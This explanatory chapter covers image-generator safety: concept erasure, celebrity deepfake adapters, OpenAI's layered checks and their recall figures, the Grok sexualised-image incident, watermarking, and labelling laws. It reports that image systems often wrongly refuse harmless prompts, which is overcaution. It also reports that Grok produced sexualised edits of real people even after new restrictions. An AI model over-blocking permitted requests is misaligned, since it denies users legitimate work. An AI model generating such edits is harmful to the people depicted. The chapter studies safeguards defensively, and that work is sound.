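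$$\min_W \sum_{i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W_{\text{old}}\, c_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j \rVert^2$$

Here $E$ lists the concepts to erase, $c_i^*$ is the replacement for each, and $P$ lists the concepts to preserve. Because the errors are squares of linear expressions, the minimum has an exact solution:

$$W = \Bigl(\sum_{i \in E} W_{\text{old}}\, c_i^* c_i^T + \sum_{j \in P} W_{\text{old}}\, c_j c_j^T\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^T + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^T\Bigr)^{-1}$$

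A small example shows where side effects come from. Suppose $W_{\text{old}}$ is a single row, $(2, 3)$. The artist's vector is $(1, 0)$, so its output is 2, and the edit should change this to 1, the output for "art". A style to preserve has the vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the output 3.6. The new row $(1, 3.75)$ gives exactly 1 for the artist and 3.6 for the preserved style. But it also changes the output for a style on neither list, with the vector $(0.8, 0.6)$, from 3.4 to 3.05.

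In tests that erased one of ten kinds of object at a time, UCE removed more than ESD and did less harm. The figures are the percentages of pictures in which a classifier recognized the requested object:

| What the prompt requested | Original model | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The erased object | 78.2 | 12.6 | 2.6 |
| One of the other nine objects | 78.2 | 63.2 | 79.8 |

UCE removed less nudity than ESD (49% against 64%) because it changes only the layers that depend on the prompt. The ESD paper reported 83% for ESD on the same benchmark, so these percentages depend on details of the test and aren't comparable across papers.

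Erasing many concepts at once eventually ruins the model. The researchers took 1,000 artists, erased some and put the rest on the list to preserve. They then measured ordinary pictures that had nothing to do with those artists:

| Artists erased | Match with the prompt (CLIP score) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 50 | 31.22 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
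| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

This may be partly because Stable Diffusion 1.4's word vectors have only 768 entries, so a matrix generally cannot satisfy 1,000 separate conditions exactly. *SPEED* (2025) shows that errors on preserved concepts add up as more concepts are erased.

MACE, a 2024 method, trains a LoRA adapter for each concept to be erased and then combines the adapters with a formula. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), it can erase up to 100 concepts at once but takes a lot of computation and doesn't work on autoregressive models, which include some of the newer image generators.

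ESD's developers argued that erasure would make weights safe to publish, because users can't switch it off as they can a filter. However, *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) tested seven methods and found that they often made concepts harder to generate without removing them, and that more thorough removal tended to do more damage to unrelated content. Erasure can still prevent accidental results and discourage casual misuse, but a provider shouldn't rely on it as the only safeguard for a model that anyone can download.

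### Adapters that depict real people

The provider of a hosted model can tighten its filters, ban a user or withdraw the model. Once a provider has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies or see what people make with them. Users can also add abilities the original model didn't have, for instance with a LoRA adapter that lets it depict a particular person.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted such additions on Civitai, a site where users share image models. By the end of 2024, the site had 34,439 models with the tag "Celebrity", 80% of them LoRA adapters. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. One account had uploaded 975 of the models, while about half the uploaders had uploaded only one.

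The researchers also examined about 2,000 models depicting real people on Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger site for AI models of all kinds. Of these, 96% depicted women, and none of the descriptions mentioned the person's consent. Not all the subjects were famous. One Civitai model tagged "Celebrity" depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

On Civitai, 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy" and fewer than 1% had an explicit tag such as "nude". The explicit tags probably understate the sexual use, since the site's rules gave uploaders a reason to avoid them. Downloads don't show what people made with the models, and the researchers generated no pictures themselves.

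Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents, but still hosted almost 200 of these models. Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people without clearly prohibiting the models that could make them. Its stricter rule against photorealistic depictions of minors seemed to work better, as the researchers found no models advertised for that purpose. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models and images depicting real people. The ban can't remove copies that users have already downloaded.

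Most recent laws regulate images rather than models. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it a crime to create such an image of an adult or to ask someone else to create one. A British bill introduced in February 2025 instead proposed an offence of making or supplying image generators designed to produce child abuse material.

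### The case for openness

Like much of the research on control, the erasure experiments above used Stable Diffusion, whose weights outsiders could inspect and change. LAION argues that open data has a similar benefit. Stanford's researchers could find the abuse material because the dataset was public, while outsiders cannot search a company's private training data in the same way.

Besides finer control, openness gives users privacy, because a model running on their own computer doesn't send prompts to a provider. It also limits the power of any one company to decide what people may depict. UCE needs only a name and a minute of computing to remove an artist's style, and a provider could use a similar edit on a politician or a protest symbol. Customers of a hosted service would have no original model to compare with the edited one.

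But the people harmed by open models are often not the ones who benefit from them. Someone whose face was used to train an adapter gains little from other people's freedom to train one, and may not know the adapter exists.

Some organizations try to keep the benefits of release while reducing the risk. OpenAI published only a small, filtered version of GLIDE, which let researchers study the method without access to the full model. LAION asks people who want the repaired dataset to state their affiliation and accept conditions of use. This discourages casual misuse, but it can't stop an approved user from passing on a copy.

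## Checking requests and images before delivery

A company that runs its own image model can refuse requests and withhold pictures, so it doesn't have to remove every unwanted ability from the weights. OpenAI uses several checks in a row, which it calls a safety stack, and publishes test results for them in its system cards.

### A request's path through the checks

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a senator and types "show him being led away in handcuffs". In version 2.5, a language model first compares the request with OpenAI's policies and can refuse it before the image generator receives anything. If the request passes, a second model, trained to interpret both text and pictures, checks everything going into the generator. OpenAI calls this the safety reasoning model. It also checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

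OpenAI also analyses uploaded pictures and prompts together to detect malicious edits. A portrait of a senator and a prompt for a man in handcuffs are each harmless, but together they produce a fake photograph of the senator's arrest.

OpenAI runs other checks later. Its automated systems and human reviewers look for patterns of misuse to find people seeking help with biological weapons, and the company suspends some of the accounts involved. To find child sexual abuse material (CSAM), it compares content with digital fingerprints of known images and runs a classifier on uploads to detect new images. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company reports every upload of or request for CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organization that collects these reports, and bans the account. If the user came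 through another company's app, OpenAI notifies the developer, who also loses access if they fail to deal with a persistent pattern of abuse.

In November 2026 OpenAI added warnings for people who try to find abuse material through ChatGPT. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company removes the conversation, pauses access for 24 hours and directs the person to specialist help. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

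### What the checks caught in Images 2.0

OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 with 3,112 prompts it had designed to produce forbidden pictures. An automatic grader classified the results by the consensus of ten judgements, and OpenAI then measured which of the forbidden pictures each check would have caught. It repeated the prompts in thinking mode, where the model plans before drawing, and ran them more than once because the first run produced so few forbidden pictures.

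| Result | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The percentages for the checks are recall, the share of truly bad pictures that a check catches. In instant mode, the image check missed 87 bad pictures and the prompt check missed 156. If the two checks made their mistakes independently, the expected number missed by both would be

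$$685 \times \frac{87}{685} \times \frac{156}{685} \approx 20$$

The actual number was 27, so the checks tended to miss the same pictures, though with numbers this small, chance could explain much of the difference. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 56, close to the actual 58. A provider that adds a second check can't assume it will catch its usual share of the pictures the first one misses.

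Thinking mode produced bad pictures less than a third as often as instant mode, because OpenAI trained it to turn harmful requests into harmless ones. But the checks missed a larger share of its bad pictures, perhaps because the training had already prevented the most obvious ones. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so bad pictures that both checks missed made up 0.87% of all pictures in instant mode and 0.84% in thinking mode.

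OpenAI also reports that about 99% of the outputs in both modes were safe. This figure includes pictures that were harmless to begin with, so recall is a better measure of the checks. Neither figure measures how often ordinary users receive forbidden pictures, because they seldom write prompts like these.

The automatic grader adds another uncertainty. If it misses the same unsafe pictures as the safety model, those pictures will count as safe, and the measured recall will be too high. OpenAI reports no comparison between the grader and human judges.

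### Versions 2.5 and 2.6

For version 2.5, OpenAI sorted the outcome of each adversarial prompt into three groups: a safe picture, a block, or an unsafe picture that would have reached the user. Unsafe pictures would have reached the user for 1.09% of prompts with Sunburst, the variant for precise work, and 1.41% with Flare, the faster one. The rate for Images 2.0 on the same prompts was 1.64%, nearly twice the 0.87% in its own system card. The tests must therefore differ, so results from different cards aren't directly comparable.

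The table shows Sunburst's results for some of the policy areas, as percentages of prompts.

| Policy area | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Unsafe shown by Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 | 2.07 |
| Violence and gore | 83.1 | 16.3 | 0.64 | 1.93 |
| Extremism | 84.6 | 15.4 | 0.00 | 2.56 |
| Political | 90.4 | 9.2 | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| Abuse | 72.9 | 25.4 | 1.69 | 2.54 |
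| Wrongdoing | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 | 2.45 |
| All areas | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 | 1.64 |

For sexual content, nearly all the protection comes from blocking. For political prompts, the system usually produces an acceptable picture instead.

Sunburst's rates of unsafe pictures are lower in most areas, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The percentages for extremism are consistent with a test of 39 prompts, so the drop from 2.56% to zero is a single picture. For sexual content, they are consistent with 193 prompts, with four unsafe pictures from Images 2.0 and one from Sunburst. OpenAI used the McNemar test, which counts only the prompts on which two systems had different outcomes. If Sunburst's one failure was on a prompt that Images 2.0 also failed, the systems differed on three prompts, each time in Sunburst's favour. If two equally safe systems differed on three prompts,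 all three differences would favour the same system $2 \times (1/2)^3$ of the time, or 25%.

OpenAI has since published a card for version 2.6, according to its *Deployment safety* page. These cards could show whether protection improves over time, but only if OpenAI keeps the prompts and grading the same or retests the previous version, as it did for 2.5.

### The precaution on biology

A picture can also be dangerous because of the information in it. OpenAI asked Images 2.0 for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make biotoxins or other dangerous substances, and a bioweapons expert reviewed the results. The expert judged a few of them accurate enough that they could potentially help. OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards it uses for models with high biological capability. It adapted its biological safety policy for images and had the safety reasoning model apply the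 adapted policy to all of the generator's inputs and outputs.

OpenAI tested this check on 772 pictures and found that its precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall were comparable to those of OpenAI's text checks. OpenAI didn't give the figures.

For version 2.5, OpenAI adapted tests it normally uses for language models. The model had to write its reasoning and answer inside a picture, and OpenAI graded only the answer. Both variants stayed below the company's thresholds for high capability in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI kept the biological safeguards anyway. This seems sensible, because testing whether a model can answer hard questions may not show whether it can draw a clear diagram that makes known facts easier for a novice to use.

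### Checks by Google and by developers themselves

Unlike OpenAI's image service, Google's interface for Imagen can give developers rounded scores for categories such as violence, politics and religion. These scores show how close a picture came to the limit, but not how many bad pictures get through.

Someone who runs an open-weight model has to supply any checks, though Stable Diffusion came with a simple one in 2022 that covered sexual content but not violence. It used CLIP to turn the finished picture into a vector and compared this with 17 stored vectors for sexual concepts. If the picture's vector was too similar to any of them, the software replaced the picture with a black square.

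CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, from the research group that helped create Stable Diffusion, has "More information needed" in place of the training data, the test data and most other details. Its section on bias quotes tests by CLIP's developers, in which CLIP identified gender correctly more than 96% of the time but age only about 63% of the time. This low accuracy on age is a serious weakness in the basis for a sexual-content filter, because the filter has to be strictest for images of children.

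Developers can also use OpenAI's free moderation model. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists 13 categories of harmful content, but the model checks images for only six, which cover sexual content, violence and self-harm. It checks for hate and harassment only in text. The published scores, from 2024, are also only for text. They range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, where 1 means the model catches everything without false alarms.

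### Harmless requests that get blocked

When bad pictures are rare, even an accurate check can block far more harmless ones. The precision of a check is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of pictures that are bad, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the share of harmless pictures that the check wrongly flags. Suppose one picture in 10,000 is bad, the check catches 96% of the bad ones, and it wrongly flags 1% of the rest. At 4 billion pictures a week, it would stop 384,000 bad pictures and about 40 million harmless ones. Fewer than one blocked picture in 100 would be bad.

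In November 2026, OpenAI released a CSAM classifier that it offers free to vetted organizations. OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer user uploads than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. If the existing tool flagged 100 images and 20 were abusive, the new one would flag 52, including the same 20, so precision would rise from 20% to 38%.

Early users of the classifier measured different things. Reviewers at the AI company fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. The rest weren't necessarily harmless, since they could have included known material. At invideo AI, which makes video software, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but a company may also close a case without a ban because it lacks evidence.

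OVERT, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether image generators wrongly refuse harmless prompts. It contains 4,600 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and 1,785 harmful prompts. A test needs both kinds, because a system that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful prompts alone. Wrong refusals were widespread among the leading models tested with OVERT.

OpenAI measured wrong refusals in its 2025 system card for GPT-4o's image generator, but not in the cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5. Those cards use only adversarial prompts, so every block counts as a success. The closest evidence is the share of those prompts that ended in a safe picture, which rose from 75.2% with Images 2.0 to 77.0% with Sunburst and 79.4% with Flare. Both increases are statistically significant and suggest that OpenAI found acceptable answers to more of the difficult requests, but they don't show how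 often it blocks ordinary ones.

Complaints from users can reveal individual errors. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes requesting six pictures from GPT-Image-2 with the less strict filter and receiving only an error message. The developer says such requests always succeed in ChatGPT. This is one person's account, but it points to a practical problem. An app that receives only an error can't tell its user which picture caused it.

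### Rules that depend on context

Many mistakes happen because the same picture can be acceptable for one purpose and not for another. OpenAI's moderation model defines violent content as anything that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", which would include a surgeon's training slides and a news photo from a war. Its definition of sexual content excludes sex education, but a picture of a breast examination could be meant for a medical leaflet or for sexual use. The model returns a score for each category so that developers can set their own limits, and a hospital's app can allow more images of injuries than a children's app. A general service such as ChatGPT has both kinds of users and often can't verify why they want an image.

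Satire is hard to check because it may be meant to offend. In the test of version 2.5, OpenAI grouped religious satire with fabricated pictures of real people and attempts to evade the rules, all of which it says its checks should protect against. Sunburst showed unsafe pictures for 1.64% of the prompts in this group. That figure measures how well the system enforces OpenAI's rule, and someone who considers religious satire legitimate speech would count some of the blocks as errors.

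Over-detecting and under-detecting self-harm can hurt the same people. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) warns that overly aggressive detection can put vulnerable young people under surveillance when they are looking for support, while weak detection misses real crises. A drawing of a wounded arm might promote self-harm or express what its maker is going through.

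Checks can also react to particular words instead of the meaning of the text. The training data for OpenAI's moderation models linked the names of some groups with hateful text, so OpenAI generated examples by filling templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a group of people or an object like a black blanket. Adding 69,000 such examples to the training data of an earlier model raised its average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

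### Sexualised pictures from Grok

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X used xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexualised pictures. Most of the people shown were women, and some were children. A user could reply to a stranger's photo with an instruction, and the edited picture appeared publicly in the thread. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days. AI Forensics, another non-profit, collected 20,000 of Grok's pictures, and 53% contained what the security company Malwarebytes describes as explicit imagery.

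Other image editors of the time could also change someone's clothes in a photo. The harm seems to have come mainly from weak checks on such edits and a design that let anyone apply them to a stranger's photo and publish the result at once.

On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers. Five days later, it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Reporters who tested the new restrictions still got sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In a second round, they got them for 29 of 43 (67%), even when they told Grok that the people shown had not consented. With so few prompts, the drop isn't clear evidence of stronger checks.

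Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January, and the European Commission followed under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. Both laws allow large fines based on a company's worldwide revenue. The regulators acted after the pictures had spread, but X could have stopped them before publication.

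### What people can still review

Reviewing all of OpenAI's 4 billion pictures a week at five seconds each would take about 5.6 million hours of work, which is about 139,000 full-time reviewers working 40 hours a week without breaks. Two months earlier, when OpenAI reported more than 3 billion pictures a week, about 104,000 reviewers would have been enough. Five seconds is also too short for difficult decisions about satire or medical pictures.

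Reviewing only flagged pictures is manageable. If the checks flagged one in 1,000, 139 people could review them all, spending five seconds on each, or about 1,700 people could spend a minute on each. OpenAI's experts review content for child abuse only when a classifier has flagged it. This protects the privacy of most users, but the reviewers' decisions provide no information about the abuse that the classifiers miss.

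Random samples can reveal some of those misses. At the same speed, one person could view 10,000 pictures in about 14 hours. If one picture in 1,000 breaks a rule, the sample should contain about ten. If the rate is one in a million, OpenAI's users would make 4,000 such pictures a week, but the sample would have only a 1% chance of containing any. Random samples therefore work for common errors, including wrongly blocked requests, if reviewers also sample refusals. Finding rare and serious harm requires targeted searches.

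People can also decide the rules and test whether the automatic checks apply them correctly. The law makes this testing harder for child abuse material. OpenAI points out that creating such material is illegal in the United States, even to test a model's safeguards. François and colleagues propose that a trusted organization such as NCMEC keep a secure collection of verified images and run companies' classifiers on it, so that developers get results without handling the images.

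Outsiders need those results to judge how far they can trust a classifier. In April 2026, François and colleagues wrote that child-safety tools lacked even basic public documentation. They counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for previously unknown abuse material. Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API accounted for most of the use that platforms had disclosed. OpenAI (2026) then published a model card with its new classifier, describing the classifier's limitations and its performance across demographic groups. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) praised this as a rare move in a field with very little transparency. One of them, Camille François, is the founding president of ROOST, which OpenAI has engaged to help share access to the classifier, so the praise isn't fully independent.

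Appeals let people correct individual decisions. In its rejection message, OpenAI invites anyone who thinks the rejection is a mistake to contact the company. This can uncover wrongly blocked requests, but a user who wanted a harmful picture and received it has no reason to complain. A person shown in the picture does have a reason, but usually learns of the picture only after someone has shared it.

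## Marking and recognising generated images

Once a picture has left the service that made it, the provider can no longer block it, and viewers usually have only the file from which to work out its origin. Providers therefore record the origin in the file or hide a watermark in the picture's pixels. If neither survives, viewers have to judge from the picture itself whether it was generated.

### Signed records

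C2PA is an open standard for recording a file's history, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. In a sample check result from OpenAI, the record shows the issuing company, the model and the time of generation to the second. OpenAI says the record includes nothing about the user or the prompt. Camera makers and news organizations use the same standard, so a picture with a C2PA record wasn't necessarily made by AI.

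A digital signature ties the record to one picture. The provider's software computes a hash of the image data, a short code that changes if even one pixel changes. It puts the hash in the record and signs the record with a private key that only the provider holds. To check a picture, software computes the hash again and compares it with the recorded one. It then tests the signature with the provider's public key and checks whether that key belongs to a trusted issuer.

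If someone turns the red cube blue and leaves the record in place, the hashes no longer match and the check fails. If they rewrite the record to say that a camera took the picture, the signature is no longer valid.

Deleting the record is much easier than faking it, and it often happens by accident. A screenshot copies the visible pixels but not the record, and many platforms remove the record when they compress uploaded pictures. The resulting file looks like one that never had a record.

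### How SynthID hides a mark in the pixels

An invisible watermark is part of the picture, so a screenshot copies it too. Google uses a system called SynthID, which by October 2025 had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe how it works. One neural network, the encoder $f$, makes slight changes to a finished picture $x$. Another, the decoder $g$, looks for those changes. The two train together to minimize

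$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))), +1) + \ell(g(\tau(x)), -1)\bigr] \quad \text{with} \quad d(x, f(x)) \le \epsilon$$

Here $\tau$ is a random everyday change, such as cropping or compression, and $\ell$ penalizes wrong outputs. The first term trains the decoder to output +1 ("marked") for a marked picture after that change, and the second trains it to output −1 ("unmarked") for the original. The condition on $d$ keeps the marked picture close enough to the original that people can't see the difference. A larger $\epsilon$ would make the mark easier to detect but also easier to see.

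The decoder gives each picture a score, and Google needs a rule for how high a score counts as a detection. Gowal and colleagues compare it with the scores of $n$ pictures known to be unmarked:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of unmarked pictures scoring at least as high}}{n + 1}$$

If 4 of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as the new one, $p$ is $5/10{,}000 = 0.0005$. A detector that flags pictures only when $p$ is 0.001 or less should wrongly flag at most 0.1% of unmarked pictures, provided they resemble those in the comparison set. The system can also return no verdict when the score is ambiguous.

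The researchers compared SynthID-O, a version for partner companies, with published methods on 10,000 photos and 30 kinds of everyday change. The table gives the percentage of marked pictures each method detected, with thresholds set for an average false-alarm rate of 0.1% under the strongest changes.

| Change to the picture | SynthID-O | WAM | VideoSeal 1.0 | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of quality, such as compression | 99.99 | 99.97 | 99.99 | 100 |
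| Spatial changes, such as cropping and rotation | 99.98 | 84.3 | 67.6 | 25.5 |
| Several changes together | 99.96 | 96.1 | 84.8 | 49.7 |
| Several changes together, at their strongest | 98.06 | 56.0 | 31.2 | 27.5 |
| All changes | 99.98 | 90.6 | 88.8 | 72.5 |

Watermarks from all four methods survive ordinary losses of image quality, but only SynthID-O's reliably survive spatial changes. Google designed both SynthID-O and the test, and it developed SynthID with a similar list of changes in mind, which probably favours SynthID-O. People who rated the images found the most visible flaws in those marked by StegaStamp.

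SynthID-O can store 136 bits in the mark, enough to identify which model or customer a picture came from. Pictures with little texture are harder to mark invisibly. Gowal and colleagues say a provider can leave nearly uniform pictures unmarked.

### Stable Signature

Stable Signature, a method published by researchers at Meta and Inria in 2023, builds a watermark into the image generator. The researchers first trained a network to read a 48-bit message from a picture. They then fine-tuned the decoder of a latent diffusion model until every picture it produced contained the same message. Marking the pictures therefore takes no extra step, and someone who downloads the model can't remove the watermark by deleting a line of code.

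To check a picture, the software reads 48 bits and counts how many match the model's message. If the bits from an unmarked picture were like coin tosses, the chance of at least 41 matches would be

$$\sum_{i=41}^{48} \binom{48}{i} \frac{1}{2^{48}} \approx 3.1 \times 10^{-7}$$

or about one in 3.2 million. The developers reported detecting more than 90% of pictures cropped to a tenth of their original content, with a false-alarm rate below one in a million. Gowal and colleagues warn that bits read from real pictures don't behave like fair coins, so they measured SynthID's false alarms on actual pictures instead.

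Google chose to add its watermark after generation so that one detector can cover all its models. A watermark built into each generator could require a separate detector for every version. A determined person can still remove a watermark, whichever method the provider uses.

Someone could also forge a mark to make a genuine photo look generated. As a defence, Gowal and colleagues suggest storing a compact fingerprint of each generated picture and accepting a mark only if the picture also matches a stored fingerprint. The company would have to delete old fingerprints, because storage costs and false matches grow with the collection.

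### What OpenAI's marks show

OpenAI began adding C2PA records to DALL-E 3's pictures in 2024. In May 2026 it added SynthID watermarks, as announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), and opened a public page where anyone can check a picture for both. The C2PA record contains more detail, but the watermark is more likely to survive. The sample result mentioned above shows the opposite, with a trusted C2PA record and no detectable watermark.

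A positive result means that an OpenAI tool probably processed the picture, but it doesn't show how much the tool changed. If a newspaper uses ChatGPT to brighten a genuine photograph of a senator, the result can carry the same marks as a fabricated picture of the senator's arrest. A mark also doesn't show whether a picture is true or whether it will harm anyone.

A negative result is even less informative. The picture may have lost its marks, or it may come from another company's model or an open-weight model whose user switched marking off. OpenAI also doesn't guarantee full coverage for pictures made through its developer interface with GPT-Image-1 and 1.5, which it plans to retire. OpenAI's page therefore doesn't rule out the use of the company's tools when it finds no marks.

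### Recognising pictures without marks

People aren't good at recognising generated pictures by eye. In a 2025 Microsoft study, more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements of whether pictures in an online quiz were real or generated. They were right 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They did best with portraits and had particular trouble with landscapes. Generators have improved since then, so viewers would probably do worse on the newest pictures.

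Classifiers can do much better on pictures from generators they were trained to recognise. In 2024 OpenAI reported that its classifier caught about 98% of DALL-E 3's pictures and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of pictures not made by AI. But it flagged only 5% to 10% of pictures from other companies' models. OpenAI had built it to recognise DALL-E 3, so a broader classifier could do better, but the result shows that a high score on one generator is a poor guide to the score on another. Gowal and colleagues also describe OpenAI's classifier as rather fragile under some changes to a picture.

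How far to trust an alarm also depends on how common generated pictures are. Take 10,000 pictures and a detector that catches 98% of the generated ones with 0.5% false alarms:

| Generated pictures among the 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (one in ten) | 980 | 45 | 96% |
| 100 (one in a hundred) | 98 | 49.5 | 66% |

In the second row, a third of the people accused of posting a generated picture would actually have posted a real one. If the 100 generated pictures came from an unfamiliar generator and the detector caught only 10% of them, 17% of its alarms would be correct.

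A watermark detector has the same problem but a lower false-alarm rate. SynthID-O detects 99.98% of marked pictures and wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked ones. If one picture in a hundred were marked, 91% of the detector's alarms would be correct. But a platform that checked a billion unmarked pictures would still get a million false alarms, so a large platform would need a stricter threshold.

### The European rules

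Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks on generated images. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for systems already on the market, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

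The duty to add a visible label falls mainly on deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use an AI system. They must label deepfakes, meaning content that would falsely appear authentic. A picture of a talking cat needs a hidden mark from the provider but generally no visible label. The rules are more flexible for satire and fiction. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that under the draft guidelines, platforms that only host other people's pictures generally aren't deployers. A deepfake may therefore reach viewers through a company with no duty under Article 50 to label it, although the EU's Digital Services Act places separate duties on the largest platforms.

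Article 50 doesn't prescribe a technique. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, offers a voluntary way to comply. According to IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news media, signatories agree to combine digitally signed metadata with an invisible watermark, to preserve existing metadata marks where feasible when their systems edit a picture, and to provide free detection. IPTC says C2PA is the only technology that meets the metadata requirements, though the code doesn't name it.

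A fact-checker may currently have to upload a suspicious picture to every provider's checking page. The code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example through a public signal in the picture that identifies the right detector. This could make marks much more useful, because viewers rarely know which company's model to suspect.

The European Commission's code (2026) had 266 signatories by 18 November, and 103 of them had signed the section on marking. They include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs. Midjourney and Stability AI aren't on the list, so they have to demonstrate compliance in another way. Garina reports that the code describes forensic detection, which looks for traces of generation without relying on a mark, as not yet reliable enough.

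### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. Its first requirements are that providers put a hidden disclosure in generated images, give users the option of a visible one and offer a free detection tool (Morgan Lewis, 2026). These duties originally applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. On 30 September a new state law removed that threshold with immediate effect, so small providers now have to comply too (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). The new law also rewrote parts of the detection and disclosure rules.

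From 1 January 2027, a 2025 amendment by the California Legislature requires large online platforms to check for provenance data and meet other duties concerning the origin of content. Device makers' duties begin in 2028. State authorities can seek civil penalties, but individuals can't sue under the act.

China has required both visible labels and hidden metadata on generated images since 1 September 2025. A provider can leave the visible label off a picture if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but must then keep a record for at least six months. Platforms must check for the metadata and label any picture that has it. If the metadata is missing but the user declares the picture as generated, the platform labels it as possibly generated. If there is no declaration either but the platform detects other signs of AI, it labels the picture as suspected of being generated.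 The three labels show viewers how strong the evidence is, which a single "AI" label can't do.

### Whether labels reach viewers and change their minds

Before the European and Californian rules took effect, platforms often failed to show labels even when a file contained the necessary information. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA data to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real, and it did so in the description. The same month, the publication Indicator posted more than 500 generated images and videos on several large platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30% of them. These tests don't show how platforms behave now, but they do show that marking by providers isn't enough if platforms ignore the marks.

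Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues tested several kinds of label on posts with pictures or videos in two experiments with 7,579 Americans, published in 2025. Every label reduced people's belief in the accompanying claims, but labels that only identified the content as AI-generated did little to change whether people intended to engage with the posts. Lower belief isn't always an improvement, because a generated illustration can accompany a true claim.

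People can also be influenced by something they know is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky showed participants deepfake videos of people confessing to crimes or other wrongdoing. Many participants who were warned, and believed the warning, still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt. A still picture may have a weaker effect than a filmed confession, but a label on the fabricated picture of the senator's arrest might not fully protect the senator's reputation.
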